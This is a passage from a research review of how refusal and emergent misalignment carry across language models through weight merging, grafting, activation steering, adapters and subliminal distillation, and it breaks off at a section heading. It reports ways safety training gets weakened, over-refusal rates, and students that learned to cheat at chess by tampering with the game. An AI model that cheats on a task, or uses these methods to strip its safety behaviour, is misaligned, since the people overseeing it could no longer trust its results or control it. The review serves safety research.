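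*LED-Merging* (2025) reports a more direct test of refusal, using harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Attacks succeeded 61.25% of the time against a version of Llama 3 8B specialised in code, and 21.50% of the time against a safety-aligned version. Merging the two with a method that picks out the neurons important to each parent and keeps their changes from conflicting lowered the rate to 14.75%, below that of either parent. When the same method merged the safety-aligned model with a mathematics model, the result solved 52.39% of GSM8K problems, down from 79.00% for the mathematics model alone. Simply adding the weight differences produced a model that solved only 13.12%.

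*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that models that each seem safe when tested alone can produce an unsafe merge. This isn't what normally happens. As a control, the researchers merged unmodified, publicly available models, pairing a safety-trained chat model with another instruction-tuned model from the same family. The Llama 2 merge gave harmful answers to 1.9% of AdvBench prompts, compared with 3.1% and 8.1% for its parents. The Llama 3 merge did so for 3.1% (parents 1.0% and 1.9%), and the Mistral merge for 24.0% (parents 25.0% and 21.9%). A developer who merges two well-behaved models from known sources can therefore expect a result about as safe as the parents, but still has to test the merged model.

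### When refusals win the merge

A merge can also favour the parent that refuses more. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 3 1B, one to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness and the other to refuse jailbreaks. They then merged the copies with equal weight in four ways, including SLERP and DARE-TIES. SLERP follows an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line. DARE-TIES deletes randomly chosen weight changes and enlarges the rest before applying TIES.

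| Model | Harm graded correctly (%) | Jailbreaks refused (%) | Harmless prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading expert | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal expert | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

The grading expert refused almost no jailbreaks, but every merge refused them at more than 90% of the refusal expert's rate. Over-refusal also carried over to the merges, which declined between 19.0% and 27.1% of harmless prompts, compared with 26.2% for the refusal expert.

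Choudhary and colleagues trace this to the size of the weight differences. The refusal expert was trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading expert on about 9,000. Refusal training changed the weights in every layer four to five times as much as grading training did. The two sets of changes were almost unrelated in direction, with a cosine of 0.011, so they did not cancel out. TIES selects large changes by design, and where the two experts' changes to a weight went in opposite directions, it kept the refusal expert's 73.5% of the time.

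To test this explanation, they trained a new refusal expert on only 9,000 examples, and it refused 77.0% of jailbreaks. The plain average with the grading expert now refused 58.8%, and the DARE-TIES merge refused 29.2%, about the same as the starting model. Refusals were therefore easier to lose when the change behind them was smaller. But grading hardly recovered, reaching 20.0% with DARE-TIES and at most 10.5% with the other methods, so the size of the change cannot be the whole explanation.

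Averaging also halves the change that training made to each expert's weights. Half the change may be enough for refusal but too little for grading, whatever else is in the merge. Averaging the grading expert with the unmodified starting model would test this. Nutter and colleagues' bad-advice grafts had almost no effect at strength 1 but a large one at strength 3, which shows that behaviour need not change in proportion to the weights.

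Choudhary and colleagues describe this as a loss of harm recognition, but the scores don't establish that. Guessing among four grades would give about 25%, and the starting model scored 0.3%, so it must usually have failed to give a usable grade. The merged models may have failed in the same way, by refusing prompts they were supposed to grade. Their internal states may still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones even if their answers no longer reflect the difference, as probes have shown in other models.

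### Blending a model back towards its base

Merging with a base model can weaken safety behaviour even though nobody has trained the base model to misbehave. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, blended instruction-tuned models with their own base models to make them less overconfident. In its simplest form, the blend is

new weights = base weights + λ × (instruction-tuned weights − base weights)

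This grafts all the instruction training at reduced strength. Setting λ = 1 gives the instruction-tuned model, and λ = 0 gives the base model. The table gives results for Gemma 3 12B. A higher ToxiGen score is safer, and WMDP measures knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. The last two columns come from blends made with SLERP, the researchers' main method.

| λ | ToxiGen | WMDP | Instructions followed (%) | Hard mathematics (%) |
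|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1 | 55.8 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 55.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.5 | 48.5 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 | 43.0 |
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 | 16.3 |

Moving a tenth of the way towards the base model lowered the safety score by 28 points, but the model followed instructions and solved mathematics problems almost as well as before, and its hazardous knowledge hardly changed. Qwen2.5 7B showed the same pattern. At λ = 0.9, its ToxiGen score fell from 82.8 to 58.1 while its WMDP score rose from 58.4 to 62.1. A tendency instilled by safety training can therefore weaken while the model's capabilities stay intact.

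How far this applies to refusals depends on what the ToxiGen score measures. Hu and colleagues describe it as generative toxicity, meaning toxic text that the model writes. But the base Gemma model and the five blends nearest to it all scored 43.2 or 43.3. Such uniform scores would be unlikely from free writing, but one would expect them from a two-choice test on which each model gives nearly the same answer every time. If ToxiGen was run that way, the drop reflects a change in how the models label hateful statements, and their readiness to write them may have changed by a different amount. Neither ToxiGen nor WMDP measures refusals of harmful requests.

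Hu and colleagues argue that blending adds no new risk, because the base model is already public and any blend is at least as safe as the base. Their ToxiGen results don't quite support the safety claim, since all nine Qwen blends scored slightly below the Qwen base model, at 57.8 to 59.3 against 60.3. The argument also leaves out usefulness. The base Gemma model followed only 19.4% of the test instructions, while the blend at λ = 0.9 followed 76.2%. A blend that follows instructions well but has lost refusals could help a malicious user more than a base model that rarely follows them. Hu and colleagues do advise thorough safety testing before a blended model is deployed.

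Going past λ = 1 did not strengthen the instruction-tuned model. Its instruction-following score fell from 75.4% at λ = 1.1 to 10.3% at λ = 2, and its hard mathematics score fell from 55.1% to 0.6%. But the bad-advice grafts stayed coherent at strengths of 2.5 and 3, probably because a short round of LoRA training changes a model much less than full post-training does, so the same multiple moves the weights much less.

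Merging can also protect refusals when the starting model is the safer of the two. According to *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025), merging a fine-tuned model with the aligned model it came from reduces the loss of safety and improves performance on the new task, without extra safety data. A more drastic remedy is to subtract the weight difference for an unwanted behaviour. Song and Zheng report that using this method to remove bias often damages fluency and task performance, while a weaker subtraction may leave some of the bias. They also point out that the same subtraction can remove safety training.

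### From whole models to single layers

Grafts and whole-model merges change all the trained layers at once, so they can show that a weight difference carries a behaviour but not which layers carry it. Repeating a graft one layer at a time would not be enough to identify them. The complete medical-advice graft produced almost no misaligned answers at strength 1, so a single layer of it would probably produce none at that strength, even if that layer were essential. A better experiment would start from the graft at strength 3, remove one group of layers at a time, and check whether the misaligned answers stop. It would also need to add each group alone to see whether any is sufficient.

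Choudhary and colleagues looked inside their merged models, but at a different unit, the attention head. Each attention sublayer has several heads that work in parallel, and Gemma 3 1B has 104 heads across its 26 layers. For each model, the researchers searched for the smallest set of heads that preserved its performance when they replaced the output of each remaining head with that head's average. The grading expert needed 76 heads and the refusal expert 63, with 46 in common. The heads that a merged model no longer needed were scattered over all depths, so the damage to grading was not confined to one region.

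The heads that a merged model still needed also did not predict its behaviour well. Every merge still needed 49% to 65% of the grading expert's heads, but none graded more than 12.9% of prompts correctly. The DARE-TIES merge still needed only 5 of the 17 heads that had mattered only to the refusal expert, yet it refused more jailbreaks than any other merge. Choudhary and colleagues reported one set of heads per model and acknowledged that other sets might work equally well. Their search also left out the MLPs, which carried over most of the refusals in Zong and colleagues' transplants.

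## Moving activations instead of weights

Unlike merges and grafts, activation methods leave the recipient's weights unchanged. They transfer what the donor's layers computed on some input into the recipient's activations as it runs, without copying the donor's weights.

To patch between two checkpoints of one model, the experimenter runs both on the same text and replaces the recipient's state after a chosen layer with the donor's. The experimenter can also patch something smaller, such as the output of a single sublayer or attention head. If the recipient is generating an answer, the donor must run alongside it and process each new word. Lee and colleagues used this kind of patching to find the depth at which harmful training had disabled refusal.

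Steering adds a fixed direction to the recipient's activations, as with the refusal directions that work across languages. It takes less compute because the experimenter no longer needs the donor once the direction has been calculated. But it makes the same change for every prompt, whether harmful or not.

### Preferences in a small Llama model

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, patched states from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct into its base model. The test used 80 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the more helpful or less harmful answer. For each pair, Chaudhury calculated

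margin = log P(preferred answer) − log P(rejected answer)

Patching raised the margin, mostly in the middle layers of the 16-layer network. A regression used to select the layers that best predict the gain kept only layer 8, counting from zero. Chaudhury concludes that preference training acts through a narrow group of middle layers.

The numbers behind this conclusion are hard to interpret. The coefficient for layer 8 is negative (−0.18), so patching produced smaller gains on pairs where the two models differed more at that layer. In another test, patching only the four largest components of the tuned model's states had about the same effect as patching the whole states (161.6 against 160.3). The paper attributes about 15% of the variance to those components in its text but lists a variance ratio of 0.986 in its table.

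An effect of 160 is also suspiciously large, because it multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by e^160. States saved from preferred answers raised the margin, while states saved from rejected answers lowered it. The description of the method doesn't rule out that the experiment wrote states from one answer into a run on the other. That mismatch would explain both results, because it would make the second answer extremely improbable whatever the model had learned about preferences.

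Even a sound result of this kind would provide little evidence about refusals, because the margin only compares two existing answers. A base model could come to favour the better answer without ever generating a refusal.

### Maps between models of different sizes

Activations can also pass between models of different sizes through a learned map, like the ones that join layers of unrelated models. Experimenters fit a matrix W to the two models' states on the same harmless texts. They can then pass a direction d found in the donor through the map and add the result to the recipient's state:

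d′ = Wd / ‖Wd‖

In the 2025 conference paper *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues used learned maps between models' activations for two safety tasks, refusing harmful prompts and removing backdoors. They report that the transferred directions changed the recipients' outputs in predictable ways across models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They think developers could use small models to align larger ones more efficiently. They also trained a map between a base model and its fine-tuned version, which worked as a switch between the two models' behaviours.

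In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) report effect sizes for a related behaviour, unsafe tool calls. Their models could call tools, for example to filter job candidates. Because a model can refuse in words and still make the harmful call, they counted the calls. They found a direction associated with unsafe calls in each small model, mapped it into a larger related model, and subtracted it there. Unsafe calls fell by 7.65 percentage points in Ministral-3-14B and by 35.15 points in Llama-3.1-70B. They did not test subtraction in the third larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, because it made no calls of the relevant kind in the trials used to choose the subtraction strength.

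Two checks support these results. Random directions of the same strength changed the recipients' rates by at most 1.63 points, and accuracy on ordinary English tool-use tasks never fell by more than 2.84 points. The size of the Llama effect is much less certain because it ranged from 12.38 to 38.62 points depending on which language model judged the calls. Two of the judges disagreed on 58.93% of 952 candidate calls, and no person checked the labels.

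In a third check, adding the mapped direction to Llama-3.1-70B, instead of subtracting it, raised unsafe calls by 27.50 points. Bonás and colleagues also built a direction after shuffling the labels marking which inputs had led to unsafe calls. This direction should have carried no information about safety, yet adding it raised unsafe calls by 46.50 points. The size of the effect in that test is therefore not evidence that a specific safety signal transferred from the small model to the large one.

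### Pasting a refusal adapter

Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Command-V*, transfer a small trained module, called an adapter, whose push depends on the prompt. For a state h, the adapter calculates

change(h) = W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

They trained adapters in every other layer of a donor, using 10,000 harmful and harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. To paste an adapter into another model, they convert the recipient's state into the donor's form with a matrix A, let the adapter calculate its change, and convert that change back with a matrix B:

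new h = h + B · change(Ah)

The method matches layers by relative depth, so a layer halfway up one model corresponds to a layer halfway up the other. The matrices are fitted by least squares to the two models' states on 1,030 general prompts, and the calculation took a few seconds on a laptop.

There are fewer prompts (1,030) than numbers in a state (3,072 in the smaller model and 4,096 in the larger). Unless some prompts are redundant, the matrices therefore fit every example exactly, and they discard any part of a new state that is not a combination of those examples. Since a perfect fit on the general prompts is guaranteed, only tests on other prompts can show whether the conversion works.

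Wang and colleagues used adapters in both directions between Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They tested 2,000 harmful jailbreaks, with Llama Guard as the judge, and read the answers to 221 harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks.

| Recipient and measure (%) | Unmodified | Adapter trained on this model | Adapter pasted from the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, unsafe answers to jailbreaks | 36.85 | 28.55 | 20.40 |
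| 8B, harmless prompts declined | 1.36 | 2.26 | 4.52 |
| 3B, unsafe answers to jailbreaks | 31.30 | 12.20 | 16.4 |
| 3B, harmless prompts declined | 3.17 | 8.60 | 14.48 |

Pasting made both models safer, but they also refused more harmless prompts, as happened with Zong and colleagues' weight transplants. In the 3B model, the pasted adapter was worse than direct training on both safety and over-refusal. In the 8B model, it prevented more unsafe answers than direct training, but the number of harmless prompts the model refused doubled from 5 to 10.

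The good result in the 8B model is probably partly due to a weak comparison. Training had lowered the 3B donor's unsafe rate by 19 points, but direct training lowered the 8B model's by only 8, so the pasted adapter came from the more successful run. Earlier in training, the 8B model's own adapter had reached 21.05%, almost the same as the pasted one. The 2025 abstract claims that the method matches or exceeds direct fine-tuning, but the conference version of *Command-V* (Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) claims only that the method matches it.

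### A close fit that fails in use

In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) tried to pass whole states from a model with 160 million weights to one with 410 million, to answer questions that need several steps of reasoning. Their linear map produced states close in direction to the recipient's own, with a cosine of about 0.97. The table gives the share of 396 answers that contained the correct word or phrase, averaged over three runs for methods that varied between runs.

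| State used at the chosen layer | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Recipient's own state | 8.84 |
| Own state plus 1% of the mapped state | 9.26 |
| Blend of own and mapped states (strength 0.3) | 4.88 |
| Mapped state | 0.25 |
| Mapped state, rescaled to normal length | 0.76 |
| Mapped state from a different question | 0.59 |

Adding a small amount of the mapped state made no reliable difference, and replacing the recipient's state with it destroyed the recipient's answers. The mapped states had an average length of 0.85, compared with 68.70 for the recipient's own, but correcting the length barely helped. Mapped states from the right question worked hardly better than those from the wrong one, so there is no sign that the recipient could use any question-specific information in them. Writing the recipient's own states back through the same software left its score unchanged, which rules out a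 fault in the procedure.

Even when two states of equal length have a cosine of 0.97, the component of one perpendicular to the other is nearly a quarter of its length. States for different questions may share most of their content and differ by less than that, in which case the map's errors would obscure the differences between questions.

This may also explain why Command-V and PRISM succeeded with similar maps. Suppose a map's error is a quarter of the length of the vector it maps. Replacing a state of length 70 then introduces an error of about 17, while adding a mapped change of length 4 to the recipient's own state introduces an error of 1. The Pythia result is therefore good evidence against replacing whole states through a linear map, but weak evidence against steering with mapped directions. It also comes from one pair of very small models that answered fewer than one in ten questions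 correctly to begin with, on a capability task unrelated to refusals.

### A misalignment direction in another checkpoint

Grafting a weight difference can carry emergent misalignment into another version of a model. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tried to do the same with a single activation direction. They worked with Qwen2.5 models that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. They subtracted a model's average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned ones, then added the resulting direction at a late layer of another checkpoint that shared only its pretraining with the source.

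With directions from three separate training runs, the recipient gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time on average, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same size (roughly 23 answers in 800 against 9). In a larger test with 2,000 answers per condition, the rates were 3.55% with the direction, 0.90% with a random one and 0.55% with none. An unrelated direction, for sentiment, gave 0.38%. The effect is small but seems specific to the misalignment directions. Applying the directions more strongly made the answers incoherent, and a fourth training run produced too few misaligned answers to calculate a direction.

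Drake and Eberstadt also removed directions from a model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction cut its misalignment rate from 21.4% to 9.8%. The rate did not fall when they removed a random direction, which left it near 22%, or the direction taken from the insecure-code models. The model's misbehaviour therefore depends only partly on its own direction.

### Attention heads that three models share

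Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for parts that several misaligned models use. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each fine-tuned model, they patched one attention head at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved the original model's state along the fine-tuned model's misalignment direction. Of the 368 heads they tested, three ranked in the top five for all three models. Two of these heads are in layer 21 and one is in layer 18, counting from zero.

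Next they replaced the outputs of each misaligned model's top five heads with those from the original model. The table shows the share of misaligned answers across nine questions, with 16 answers to each.

| Training data | No replacement (%) | Five selected heads replaced (%) | Random heads in the same layers replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
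| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The selected heads clearly mattered more than random ones, but the evidence comes from only nine questions, and the medical model kept more than half of its misaligned answers.

To see whether the three shared heads do the same job in each model, Haseeb and Tahir moved the heads' outputs from one misaligned model to another. They scored each model by the average log-probability per token of a fixed misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. The financial model scored 0.013 normally and −0.107 with the original model's head outputs. With the medical model's outputs it scored −0.037, which recovers 0.07 of the lost 0.12, or a little under 60%. Averaged prompt by prompt, recovery in the six pairings ranged from 59% to 119%. The medical model had generated all the fixed answers. Nobody tested whether these exchanges change the text a model generates freely.

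### When directions fail to transfer

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that misaligned models share one general direction. In OLMo 3.1 32B, they found that the directions from models trained on medical and financial advice were similar, with an average cosine of 0.77 across layers, but those from models trained on medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04).

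The format of the training data seems to explain much of this. In Qwen2.5-32B, the direction from bad medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the direction from unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Both datasets are written as ordinary chat. When Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as code with the same content, the cosine similarity with the original direction fell to 0.46. Changing the format also made training produce misalignment 52.5% less often on average.

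They then removed directions from the OLMo model trained on medical advice. Removing its own direction lowered the misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. The published comparison does not include removing a random direction, so it is unclear whether the increase has anything to do with misalignment. Since the two directions are nearly unrelated, the removal may have damaged something else that kept the model's answers safe.

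These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest.

| Study | Donor's training | Recipient's training | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drake and Eberstadt | Insecure code | Shares only pretraining with donor | Add direction | More misalignment than with a random direction |
| Haseeb and Tahir | Harmful advice | Harmful advice on another topic | Exchange outputs of three heads | 59% to 119% of the effect recovered |
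| Drake and Eberstadt | Insecure code | Bad medical advice | Remove direction | No reduction |
| Li and colleagues | Insecure code | Bad medical advice | Remove direction | More misalignment |

The two clearest failures came from taking a direction from a model trained on code and removing it from one trained on advice. They occurred in two model families, so the choice of model is unlikely to be the main cause. Activations transferred well when donor and recipient were both trained on advice. The difference in format between code and advice may not be the whole explanation, because the two kinds of data also differ in how openly harmful they are. Li and colleagues separate these two factors with rewritten datasets, but they report removal only for the direction from the original insecure-code data.

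The two groups also measure similarity differently. Drake and Eberstadt report a cosine of 0.27 between the code and medical directions in Qwen, after rescaling the states so that a few dominant directions don't inflate every comparison. This rescaling reduced the cosine between the financial and sports advice directions from 0.57 to 0.04. Li and colleagues report high cosines between advice datasets but don't mention such a correction, so part of that similarity may be common to almost any two directions in the model.

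Refusal directions can also fail to transfer between two stages of the same model. According to *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), post-training changes the refusal direction, and the base model's direction has only a limited effect on the post-trained version. Earlier work had successfully transferred the direction from an instruction-tuned model to its base. A developer therefore can't assume that a refusal direction that transfers one way between two stages will also transfer the other way.

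### Why a patch does not predict a transplant

In the invented two-layer model, copying weights and patching activations can give different results for the same layer. Copying the weights of the donor's higher layer into the first recipient didn't make it refuse, because its own lower layer produced too weak a harm signal. Patching in the donor's activations after the higher layer gives the recipient the donor's refusal score of 4, and it refuses. That score already reflects the harm signal from the donor's lower layer.

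Patching a whole state therefore tends to succeed more easily at higher layers. Patching after the last layer reproduces the donor's answer completely, whichever layers were responsible for it. Success at a given layer shows that the donor has computed enough of its answer by that point, but it doesn't identify which weights were responsible.

The same reservation applies to individual heads. Haseeb and Tahir replaced five heads' outputs with those from a full run of the original model, whose earlier layers also lacked the harmful training. If they had copied those heads' original weights instead, the heads would still have received input from the misaligned model's earlier layers, and more of the misalignment might have survived. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their patches include differences from earlier layers and don't isolate the weight changes responsible.

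Drake and Eberstadt's training experiments provide more direct evidence that the effects of moving activations may not carry over to the weights. They pushed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model along the misalignment direction while fine-tuning it on insecure code. The finished model was no more misaligned than one pushed in a random direction. The misalignment direction can produce the behaviour when applied to a running model, but applying it during training did not build the behaviour into the weights. Pushing another model away from the direction while training it on bad medical advice was meant to reduce misalignment, but it raised the misalignment rate from 24.2% to 49.7%. Drake and Eberstadt think the model learned to compensate for the push by relying more heavily on the direction.

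In their 32-billion-weight medical model, the behaviour was also spread widely through the weight change. When they split that change into components and restored more and more of them, the misalignment returned gradually. One direction in the activations can therefore account for half of a behaviour even though no small piece of the weights does.

Unlike copying weights, steering lets the experimenter choose how strongly to push the model, and Bonás and colleagues chose their strengths by testing the recipient. Copied weights keep the strength they had in the donor, and at that strength a graft can have almost no effect, as with the bad-advice grafts. Steering also can't show whether a transplant would be selective. A fixed direction pushes the model equally on harmful and harmless requests, while copied layers respond to each request and might make the recipient refuse only the harmful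 ones.

None of these studies patched activations and copied weights at the same place in the same pair of models. Zong and colleagues' Qwen pair would suit this comparison, because copying the MLPs of layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals in 100. Patching in the outputs of those MLPs from the donor's own run would give a second refusal count, and the difference between the two counts would indicate how much the MLPs depend on the donor's other layers.

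## Traits that pass without copied layers

A donor's behaviour can also reach another model through text alone. Developers often use distillation, which trains one model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) showed that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from text that seems unrelated to it. If researchers copy layers into a hybrid and then train it on the donor's answers, for example to repair damage from the copying, a trait in the finished model could therefore have come from the layers or from the text.

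### Owls and number sequences

In the best-known experiment, Cloud and colleagues gave the teacher a standing instruction to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Each prompt gives a few numbers and asks for up to ten more, and the researchers discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the original model, on the remaining prompts and answers, without the instruction about owls. The student often ends up with the teacher's preference. In an example reproduced in Willison's *Subliminal Learning* (2025), GPT-4.1 named the dolphin as its favourite animal before this training and the owl afterwards.

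Cloud and colleagues concluded that teacher and student must share a starting model, partly because the preference did not pass from a GPT-4.1 teacher to a Qwen student. They also had a theoretical argument, which is short in its simplest form. Suppose both models start from the same weights and fine-tuning then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount d. Let J describe how the output on some prompt responds to a small change in each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

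s = η Jᵀ J d

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's earlier change is

s · d = η ‖Jd‖²

If the student and teacher start from the same weights, one small training step that imitates the teacher's outputs, even on numbers, cannot move the student away from the teacher's weights, whatever the prompt is about. This guarantee disappears if the student starts from different weights, because its output then responds differently to weight changes. Even with shared starting weights, the guarantee doesn't extend beyond that one step, and the movement may be too small for the trait to appear.

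### The dispute over shared starting weights

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) support the original claim and propose a mechanism. They found that the teacher's instruction acts much like steering along one direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar direction. Undoing the student's change along its own direction removed more than half of the trait. Since separately trained models represent the same concept in different directions, a direction that shapes one model's numbers should have little meaning in another.

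Their behavioural tests fit this. When teacher and student were both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of answers naming the cat rose from 2.0% to 67.7%. When they trained other sizes of Qwen2.5 on numbers from the same teacher, the change was between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. They also ran the experiment between Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, using each model as the other's teacher.

| Animal | Qwen student before (%) | After OLMo's numbers (%) | OLMo student before (%) | After Qwen's numbers (%) |
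|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Dog | 10.1 | 5.2 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| Tiger | 8.4 | 2.6 | 11.3 | 6.2 |

Blank and colleagues conclude that transfer between the two models does not occur. The table rules out an effect close to the 66 points seen within one model, but there could still be a small effect. Four of the six rates fell, three of them by about half or more, so training on numbers may by itself make a model name these animals less often. The table compares each student with the untrained model, but the fair comparison would be with a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no preference.

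Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did include such control students and found transfer between different models. They used small pretrained models without chat training, mainly Pythia (160 million weights) and OLMo (1 billion). They fine-tuned the teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on the teachers' filtered number sequences under many combinations of settings, and measured the probability each student gave the animal's name as the next word. To test for transfer, they counted the students that scored higher than every control student. The last column of the table gives the median gain over the matched control for those students only.

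| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19 | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86 | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different training text | 37 | 2.1 |
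| OLMo, different initial weights, same training text | 48 | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37 | 2.5 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18 | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14 | 2.5 |

In every row, far more students beat all the controls than expected by chance. But the gains between different models are mostly small, and the medians exclude students that showed no clear effect. Some of the strongest transfers between Pythia models also came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

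The two studies' results therefore conflict less than their conclusions do. Blank and colleagues used chat models with 7 billion weights and counted the animals the models named. Tang and colleagues used much smaller models and a more sensitive measure, with a better baseline and many more training runs. Six tests between Qwen and OLMo could easily fail to show an effect of two or three points that appears in one run out of seven. Feng and colleagues also report weak transfer between different base models.

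Tang and colleagues found more transfer with a second method, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and among the small models, sharing a starting point gave no consistent advantage. This is weaker evidence against the original claim, because the teacher's probabilities cover every word in the vocabulary, including "bear", even when the text never mentions one. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely words, removing animal names from the calculation left almost no transfer from the Pythia model with 160 million weights to the one with 410 million.

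A similar doubt applies to experiments that pass preferences between model families through filtered answers to ordinary instructions. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found that people and language models can often spot traces of the preference in those answers.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues for the stricter view: a teacher encodes a preference in number patterns in an essentially random way, so only a student with nearly the same internal structure can learn the preference from them. This would explain why shuffling the numbers destroyed the effect in earlier experiments. But Tang and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random, making each number as likely to be drawn as it had been to start one of the teacher's answers. Students trained on these sequences kept 40% to 92% of the same-model transfer in Pythia, though only 5%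 to 36% in OLMo. At least in Pythia, much of the signal is in how often each number appears.

The claim that teacher and student must share a starting model is thus too strong. Cloud and colleagues seem to have moved away from it, since the version of their paper published in *Nature* in 2026 reports transfer between small digit classifiers with different initial weights, according to DAIR.AI Academy's summary, *Subliminal Learning*. Still, when students train on number sequences, the trait passes far more strongly and reliably if both models start from the same pretrained checkpoint. Sharing only the random weights from before pretraining helps much less, and in OLMo it gave no clear advantage.

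Most pairs of models that are suitable for a layer transplant come from the same pretrained model, so they are also the pairs in which traits pass most easily through training data.

### Misaligned teachers

A favourite animal is very different from a refusal, and according to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that the traits they chose were simple. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested misalignment instead. They made teachers with emergent misalignment by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on one kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice. The students started from the same Llama model, without that fine-tuning.

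They trained the students in three ways. In the first, the student imitated the teacher's answers. In the second, it matched the teacher's full set of next-word probabilities on those answers. In the third, the student wrote its own answers and the teacher supplied only the probability of each word the student chose. The prompts were either mathematics problems or ordinary requests on many topics. For the ordinary requests, the researchers removed teacher answers that another model judged misaligned or incoherent.

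| Training method | Misaligned answers after ordinary requests (%) | Misaligned answers after mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's answers | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| Teacher's probabilities on its own answers | 71.5 | 31.8 |
| Teacher's probabilities on the student's answers | 67.2 | 24.5 |

The original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%. The ordinary requests asked for advice, tutoring, criticism and summaries, the same kinds of task on which the teachers had learned to misbehave, so some subtly bad answers may have passed the filter. The mathematics results are better evidence of transfer through unrelated data, but the misalignment rates there are much lower, even though the students saw more than six times as many mathematics problems as ordinary requests.

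In one variant, the students learned to match the teacher's probabilities on the published solutions to the mathematics problems, which no model had written. The misalignment rate still reached 21.8%, although inspecting the training text would reveal no sign of it. If the teacher had been identical to the student, their probabilities would already have matched and the student would hardly have changed, so the increase must come from the teacher's fine-tuning.

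Transfer also worked in the opposite direction. When Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students with an unmodified teacher, all three methods reduced misalignment to near its original level. A hybrid that becomes safer after training on a safe donor's answers may therefore have improved because of that training rather than the copied layers. The answers in this test were unfiltered, so some probably showed the student directly how to behave.

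Refusal depends on the request, so it is more complicated than a general tendency. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a conditional behaviour can pass from teacher to student through number sequences. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student to match the teacher's probabilities on number sequences. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. They also steered a teacher to cheat at a chess task that it could win only by tampering with the game. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers.

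These results make it plausible that a tendency to refuse or comply with harmful requests could pass in the same way. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) also reports that unsafe behaviour in AI agents survived safety measures applied to the training data.

### Separating the layers from the data

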